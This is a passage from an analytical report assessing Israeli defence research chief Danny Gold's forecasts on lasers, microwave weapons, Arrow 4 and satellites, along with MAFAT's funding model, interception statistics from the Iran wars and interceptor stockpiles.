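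Gold's description of Iron Beam as a "little brother" has been accurate so far. Iron Dome's control system controls when the laser fires, and Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam*, reported that the two had been tested together against swarms. After the ministry signed a large production contract in late 2024, Gold again called Iron Beam "complementary", according to All Israel News. A year later he said it would "fundamentally change the rules of engagement". One working battery could not do that, and even 14 would leave most of the country uncovered.

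### Lasers on aircraft

An aircraft can carry a laser above the clouds, where the thinner air weakens the beam less. In June 2021 MAFAT and Elbit mounted one on a Cessna and shot down several drones. That autumn Gold told The Jerusalem Post that a target falls within a few seconds once the beam is on it. The newspaper reported that an operational prototype was a few years away and that MAFAT hoped to have a working system in about a decade, around 2031.

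In January 2026 Gold said MAFAT would demonstrate small airborne lasers within two years, but that "the more serious systems" needed much more work. At a briefing early that year, he said Iron Beam would expand to wheeled vehicles and helicopters during 2026. According to Calcalist's *Israel's missile defense enters a new phase as lasers go mobile*, he said an airborne laser for use against ballistic missiles was about a decade away.

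Gold's ten-year forecast for an airborne laser has not clearly slipped, because the 2021 and 2026 estimates covered different threats. The 2021 programme was for a range of threats, including drones and long-range rockets, while the 2026 estimate was specifically for ballistic missiles, which are much harder to stop. His shorter-term forecast has slipped, since the prototype expected a few years after 2021 had become, by 2026, a small demonstrator due by early 2028.

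Brig. Gen. Benny Aminov gave a shorter estimate in December 2026. He heads the R&D Unit, Gold's old post, although The Jerusalem Post's *Israel sees directed energy weapons as cheaper ballistic missile defense* calls both men head of MAFAT. Aminov said an airborne laser could become operational in about three years, while researchers were still exploring its use against ballistic missiles. Both estimates can be right if the first airborne laser shoots down only drones and other easier targets.

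The harder version needs far more power. American chemical lasers once reached a megawatt, ten times Iron Beam's output, before the United States stopped the project over its cost. At Kalisky's 30% efficiency, an aircraft carrying an electric laser of that strength would have to supply it with 3.3 megawatts and remove 2.3 megawatts of heat. Steinitz still expects Rafael to scale its lasers up to shoot down ballistic missiles "in the coming years", according to Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome*. Gold's forecast of a decade looks more realistic, especially given Steinitz's estimate for Iron Beam.

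### High-power microwaves

Gold says high-power microwave technology "is a totally different ballgame from lasers". A microwave weapon sends out an intense burst of radio waves. A drone's wires and circuits pick up the energy like antennas, and the resulting currents disrupt or burn out its electronics. The burst spreads as it travels, so it can hit many drones at once and does not have to stay on one spot. If all 60 drones in the earlier example were inside the beam and close enough to the weapon, it might stop them together.

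Microwaves also pass through cloud far better than laser light does. In a speech on 2 December 2026, Gold described the weapons as invisible and able to work in all weather, according to The Yeshiva World's *INVISIBLE WEAPONS*. Only the ability to work in all weather distinguishes them from the Iron Beam laser, whose beam is also invisible from a distance.

Because the beam spreads, each drone receives about a quarter of the energy at twice the distance, and the burst can also damage friendly electronics. Aminov said the weapon must be "very directional and selective", and that tests had shown this was possible. Ordinary jamming cannot stop drones that receive their commands through a fibre-optic cable, but microwaves may help because the burst attacks their circuits directly.

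Rafael and Elbit are both working on the technology. Gold said it was not yet ready but had reached a breakthrough, and he gave no date. Aminov expected the first prototypes to enter field tests in the "coming months and years", which is too vague to check.

### Arrow 4

The Arrow missiles are Israel's main defence against long-range ballistic missiles. Arrow 4 will replace Arrow 2, which is about three decades old. In early 2026 Gold expected live trials within months, and by 2 December the ministry had announced a successful first flight test. His forecast came true if "months" can mean most of a year.

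Gold called the test "a major technological leap" and said that engineers had designed the missile partly before the war and partly after it. When The Jerusalem Post asked whether Israel would fully deploy Arrow 4 before 2030, he answered, "It will be much faster," but would not give an exact date.

His confidence has some basis. Moshe Patel, who runs Israel's missile defence organisation, said his staff were working intensively to speed up preparations for serial production. The war with Iran also gives the government a strong reason to pay for it. But a first flight test is early evidence, and full deployment requires more tests, working factories and enough missiles for the batteries. Iron Beam was still not ready for regular use after passing its main trials and going through a handover ceremony. A first Arrow 4 battery before 2030 is plausible, but full deployment well before then would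 be much harder.

### Satellites and space

In 2021 Gold said that MAFAT was working on satellites weighing less than 10 kilograms. He said it would start with technology from the civilian market and add "a secret layer". Small satellites suit Israel because it launches westward over the Mediterranean to keep its rockets away from hostile territory. Flying against the Earth's rotation reduces the weight they can lift into orbit.

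Israel's satellites were useful in 2026. They photographed Iran more than 50,000 times during that year's war, according to The Jerusalem Post. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Against the Backdrop of the Campaign in Iran* (2026), Baram visited a ground station in March and reviewed real-time pictures of the fighting. Neither account credits the small satellites, so the pictures do not show whether Gold's 2021 project succeeded. Israel already had larger spy satellites, such as Ofek-16. The number of photographs also doesn't measure how sharp they were or how quickly they reached the people who needed them.

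By December 2026 Israeli officials were talking about fighting in space as well as watching from it. Avi Berger, who heads MAFAT's space work, said that Israel needed "satellites to protect our satellites" and had to know which other satellites were coming close. When The Jerusalem Post asked Gold about new attack capabilities, he replied, "Anything we can do in space, we will do." He added that existing technology could not do everything, and that Israel would increase its surveillance of the Middle East. His answer shows ambition, but it cannot be checked later because he did not confirm a space weapon or set a deadline.

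The table shows the state of his main forecasts in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Date made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full development of a powerful laser can begin in seven or eight years | 2012 | About right; first order in 2021 |
| Lasers will remain Iron Dome's "little brother" | 2012 | True so far |
| Operational airborne laser prototype in a few years, working system in about a decade | 2021 | Prototype late; system due around 2031 |
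| Iron Beam reaches initial operational capability on 30 December | December 2025 | Handover on time, but not operational in August 2026 |
| Small airborne lasers demonstrated within two years | January 2026 | Due by January 2028 |
| Arrow 4 enters live trials within months | Early 2026 | First flight test successful |
| Airborne laser against ballistic missiles in about a decade | Early 2026 | Due around 2036 |
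| Arrow 4 fully deployed "much faster" than 2030 | December 2026 | Too early to judge |

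## How does Gold say Israel can keep its technological edge?

Gold wants MAFAT to develop weapons before commanders ask for them, and to get companies, investors and foreign governments to pay for much of the work. He says this keeps Israel ahead of its enemies, but that the state spends too little on research. The wars with Iran partly support his claim that Israel is ahead. Israel and the United States stopped most of the missiles they tried to intercept, but in both 2025 and 2026 Iran got a larger share through as the fighting went on.

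### A production line of surprises

In 2021, when MAFAT had more than 1,500 projects under way, Gold told The Jerusalem Post that the directorate aimed to stay "two or three generations ahead" of Israel's enemies. He did not define a generation, which could mean decades for an interceptor like Arrow 2 and perhaps a year or two for a cheap drone.

In December 2025 Gold said the fighting had given a glimpse into a "surprise repository", according to Israel Hayom (2025), and he called MAFAT a production line for future surprises. A surprise loses much of its value once the enemy has seen it. A year later Baram said that Israel had used "a large part of our technological surprises" in three years of war, according to Israel National News' *Defense chief* (2026). Baram also described a dilemma over whether to share new technology with partners abroad or keep it for Israel. Gold's way of funding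 research makes that dilemma harder, because a foreign government that helps fund a weapon will want to know how it works.

Gold told Ynetnews that some projects start from needs in the field, while in others the technology creates the need, as the iPhone did. He says he tells commanders, "Do not tell me what missile you need or what range," and asks them to imagine how they want to fight. He says MAFAT can now demonstrate such ideas in 3D. This approach helps with inventions that no commander would think to request. But auditors can check a finished weapon against a written request, and three years into the Iron Dome project the military had still not written one.

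Gold also wants to adapt civilian inventions. "We don't want to start from the beginning if it's already there," he said in 2021. One of his examples was bacteria that give off light near buried explosives. A drone would look for the glow, so no soldier would have to search the ground on foot. In the mid-1990s, an American researcher, Robert Burlage, had made bacteria light up in response to chemicals from landmines. A team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem had worked on similar sensors for a decade. Gold described the idea again in 2023, still as something MAFAT wanted to build.

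### Who pays for the research

The Israeli state pays at most about half the cost of developing and testing its most advanced weapons, according to Ynetnews' interview with Gold. The article gives no breakdown of how much of the rest comes from Israeli companies and how much from foreign taxpayers.

Gold says that in joint projects with the United States "I put in 50% and they put in 50%". His half need not all be cash, because he said he can contribute "equivalent value", such as battlefield experience or knowledge from earlier work. He also named Germany, which bought the Arrow 3 interceptor, as a partner. He argued that foreign governments "are not doing me a favor" because they come for the technology.

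Gold has also looked for private money. Calcalist reported in 2021 that the defence ministry was talking to venture capital funds about investing together in startups with both military and civilian uses. In 2023, Gold told an audience in Tel Aviv that MAFAT had partners among investors from Canada, Japan and Singapore, and was raising money from some Israeli pension funds.

He still wants to "double or triple" the research budget, because other countries are increasing theirs sharply. Eleven months after that interview, Aminov, the head of the R&D Unit, said MAFAT was working to double the budget, according to Israel National News' *Israeli defense startups top $5B in IPOs and acquisitions* (2026). Another good argument for more state money, which Gold did not make, is that private investors prefer products they can sell widely, while a secret weapon meant to surprise Iran can be sold to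 very few customers.

### The "valley of death"

In February 2023, Gold used the phrase "valley of death" for the years of uncertainty between wanting a big new system and finding the money to build it, The Jerusalem Post reported. Investors often use the phrase for the period when a company has an idea or a prototype but no large customer yet. Many companies run out of money in this period because they have to pay their engineers while the buyer decides. Gold had faced the same uncertainty over funding with Iron Dome, when he lined up private investors as a fallback.

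Gold's remedy was to start working with startups sooner. He said researchers who wanted to work with a startup used to wait a year and could now begin in two months, and he hoped to cut the wait to two weeks. A quick first contract helps a small company survive, but the company also needs a large order, which depends on the army's budget for the following years.

At a business conference run by Globes on 2 December 2026, executives of defence technology companies were still complaining that the defence establishment does not always think long-term and that everything is "here and now". On the same day, Gold told his own conference that MAFAT's work follows a structured plan for the coming decade, according to The Yeshiva World. Both can be true, since a ten-year research plan does not commit the army to buying anything.

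### Startups and their investors

Gold says the military was using technology from about 100 startups before the war that began in October 2023, and that another 137 supplied tools during it, including ways to intercept drones and to fight underground. In January 2026 MAFAT was working with more than 300 startups. By December Gold put the number at about 330, which also included defence technology companies. These figures count partners and suppliers and don't measure how many of the tools worked well enough for the army to keep.

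A better sign of change is a competition that Gold described in December 2025. The Israel Ministry of Defense quoted him as saying that several startups beat all of Israel's major defence companies in a competition to supply advanced attack drones. Winning a contract against Rafael or Elbit is harder than getting a pilot project, though Gold did not name the startups or give the size of the order.

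The next day Col. Yishai Kohn, who heads planning and economics at MAFAT, promised startups and small and medium-sized firms a "double-digit percentage" of the following year's research budget. He also said that private investment in defence startups had passed government investment for the first time, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense-Tech Companies Working With the DDR&D Raised Over $1 Billion* (2025).

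In December 2026 Aminov said MAFAT had placed orders worth more than 1 billion shekels with startups and defence technology companies that year. He also said startups working with it had gone public or been bought in deals worth over $5 billion, four times the previous year's total for funding rounds and stock market listings. The comparison is loose because the two totals cover different kinds of deal. Both totals also reflect what investors hope to earn, which may have little to do with how a product performs in battle.

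Gold has a stake in those hopes. He said in December 2026 that venture capital funds and international investors see work with MAFAT as a sought-after endorsement, and that success on the battlefield can open markets worth billions. He spoke at a conference that MAFAT organises with Tel Aviv University, to about 3,000 people, including investors and foreign defence officials. Speakers at the 2025 conference included a partner at Sequoia Capital, an American venture capital firm, and a manager from Rheinmetall, a German arms maker. Gold also gave a keynote at DSEI, a large London arms fair, in September 2023, according to Forecast International (2023). He has good reason to stress what works at such events, and to stress the danger of falling behind when he asks for a bigger budget.

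### What 86% means

Gold told Ynetnews that Iran launched 500 missiles in the 12-day war of June 2025 and that Israel's defences intercepted 86%. The Israel Ministry of Defense gave the same rate, as a share of all missiles launched towards Israel, in *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*. Read literally, these figures mean that Israel intercepted 430 missiles and 70 got through.

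The most detailed public count is *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), written for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel. It counted 574 missile launches. Israeli officials told JINSA that 532 of those missiles threatened Israeli territory. Israel and the United States tried to stop 322 and succeeded with 273, or 85%. The other 49 hit populated areas, bases or infrastructure. The remaining 210 of the 532 probably failed in flight or fell on open ground.

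Gold's 86% is therefore almost certainly the share of interception attempts that succeeded, like Iron Dome's 90% in 2012. Interceptors destroyed only 48% of all the missiles Iran launched (273 out of 574). But the share of threatening missiles that hit was also lower than his figure suggests, at 9% (49 hits) rather than 14%. Other counts are a little higher. JINSA (2025) had earlier estimated about 57 hits on populated areas, and *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, put the number that struck Israeli soil at 59 to 64. None of these counts is fully independent, because outsiders depend heavily on what Israel releases.

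Gold's claim about drones is better supported. He said that more than 1,000 were launched and only two entered Israeli airspace, and Cicurel also counted two. About 475 of some 1,110 drones failed on their own before reaching Israel, but the defences still stopped 633 of the other 635, or 99.7%.

Israel achieved these results with American help. Cicurel estimated that the United States fired about 70% of the interceptors used against missiles, while JINSA's earlier report put the American share at 48%. That report also found that Iran's hit rate rose slightly when THAAD, an American system, was the main interceptor used. Israel's own interceptors may be better, or Iran may have been changing its tactics at the same time.

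The missiles that got through killed about 30 people and hit a hospital, a refinery and the Weizmann Institute, where damage came to about 2 billion shekels, according to Calcalist. Gold says the defences prevented about 50 billion shekels of damage, but he did not publish the calculation.

### Iran adapts

In September 2026 Gold told Globes that the Iranians "are trying to learn us and get around us". They had already had some success in the June 2025 war. The share of Iran's missiles that penetrated the defences rose from 8% in the first six days to 16% in the second half, according to JINSA figures in Ynet's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war*.

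The same thing happened faster in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported JINSA's estimate that 3% of missiles hit populated areas in the first two weeks, and about 27% between 13 and 22 March. Cluster warheads, which open in the air and scatter dozens of small bombs, caused most of the increase. Ralph Savelsberg, a missile-defence specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, wrote in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) that Iran's cluster warheads seemed to open much higher than usual. Unless an interceptor reaches the missile before it opens, the lower layers of defence face dozens of targets. In two attacks on Tel Aviv, the bombs were spread over seven or eight miles.

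Published figures for the overall results in 2026 differ. The military claimed a 92% interception rate in March. In April, according to Israel Hayom (2026), it counted about 550 missiles and 90 impacts, 64 of them from cluster missiles, so about 16% landed somewhere in Israel. Savelsberg, writing after ten weeks, used a total of 650 missiles and an interception rate of almost 90%. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst, told The New Arab that Israel had released only "fragmentary data", too little for a confident assessment.

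Savelsberg counted 24 civilian deaths, or about four for every 100 missiles, compared with about five in 2025. All but two of the victims were outside bomb shelters, so the low number reflects Israel's shelters as well as its interceptors.

The air defence audit that the State Comptroller of Israel withheld in December 2025 cannot settle this question, and it also predates the 2026 war.

Israel has a strong defence, but these figures don't fit a lead of two or three generations. Iran's hit rate rose ninefold within weeks, mainly through a type of warhead that armies have used for decades. The figures better fit Gold's other argument, that Israel has to keep developing new defences because its enemies adapt.

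### Are there enough interceptors?

In January 2026, Gold rejected reports of a shortage, according to Calcalist. "We have a lot of inventory," he said, without giving numbers. During the war that followed, JINSA noted reports that the military was letting some missiles through to save interceptors, and Savelsberg thought Israel might be rationing Arrow 3.

In July the military warned that its stocks were depleted after about 1,000 days of fighting. Azulay (2026), in *IDF warns depleted stockpiles are undermining readiness for next Iran war*, reported that an approved budget increase had not arrived, while the Treasury accused the Defense Ministry of managing its budget unlawfully. In September Boaz Levy, chairman of Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Arrow, said that factories were working around the clock and that larger stocks would need more money (Eichner, 2026, *‘I’ll never sleep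 soundly’*). However, Levy's company profits from larger orders.

The position may have improved since. On 23 November NEWSru.co.il summarised a report by the military correspondent of the Israeli newspaper Maariv, who wrote that Israel's interceptor stock exceeded the enemy's offensive capacity for the first time. According to the summary, this was due to an upgrade to David's Sling, Israel's medium-range interceptor. Even so, one interceptor per enemy missile leaves little margin, because crews sometimes fire two at the same target.

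Gal Harari, MAFAT's chief technology officer, has argued for making weapons on demand instead of storing them, because stockpiles decay and become obsolete. That would suit drones whose designs change every few months, but it is risky for interceptors. Iran fired 574 missiles in 12 days, and JINSA estimated that the United States might need 18 months to replace the interceptors it had used.

### The failure of 7 October

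The barrier around Gaza is the most serious evidence against relying on technology. Israel spent three and a half years and about 3.5 billion shekels building it, according to a Jerusalem Post article about MAFAT. The barrier ran for 65 kilometres and combined an underground wall, a six-metre fence and advanced sensors. Aviv Kohavi, then chief of staff, called it an "iron wall". On 7 October 2023, two years after it was completed, attackers led by Hamas broke through in dozens of places with explosives and bulldozers.

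The newspaper concluded that the wall had failed but did not say which parts MAFAT had developed, so the criticism applies to Israel's defence establishment as a whole. Sensors can raise an alarm, but soldiers have to be close enough to respond, so the technology made the failure worse if commanders posted fewer soldiers because they trusted the barrier.

Gold does not discuss the barrier in his interview with Ynetnews, and the interviewer does not ask about it. The closest thing to a reply from MAFAT came from Harari, who told The Jerusalem Post, "We are taking more risks after the war." He said Israel needed great innovation but that defence also required "extreme reliability". He was talking about how MAFAT should develop technology and did not address how much an army should depend on it.

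### Less American aid

Gold is also preparing for reduced American aid. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has spoken of relying less on the billions of dollars in defence grants Israel receives from the US each year. Gold told Globes that "a lot of joint production" was coming, and has offered Israeli help with Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's planned US missile shield. Such arrangements would make Israel more of a business partner to the US and reduce its role as an aid recipient.

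Gold wants Israel "not to be dependent on anyone". He says MAFAT is moving production lines to Israel and making materials there that the country used to import. The ministry has also ordered Israeli-made infrared sensors worth hundreds of millions of shekels, under a programme to strengthen domestic component production.

These aims conflict when both countries run short of interceptors. An Iron Dome factory has opened in the United States, although Gold says most of the increase in production is in Israel. By summer 2026 the American stock of THAAD interceptors had fallen to about 250, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Ayoub (2026) argued in *America’s interceptor shortage is forcing Israel to rethink military aid* that such shortages are pushing Israel towards its own production and joint development. But a shared factory would not replace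 the American batteries and warships that helped defend Israel in June 2025, and Israel would need far more interceptors of its own to manage without them.
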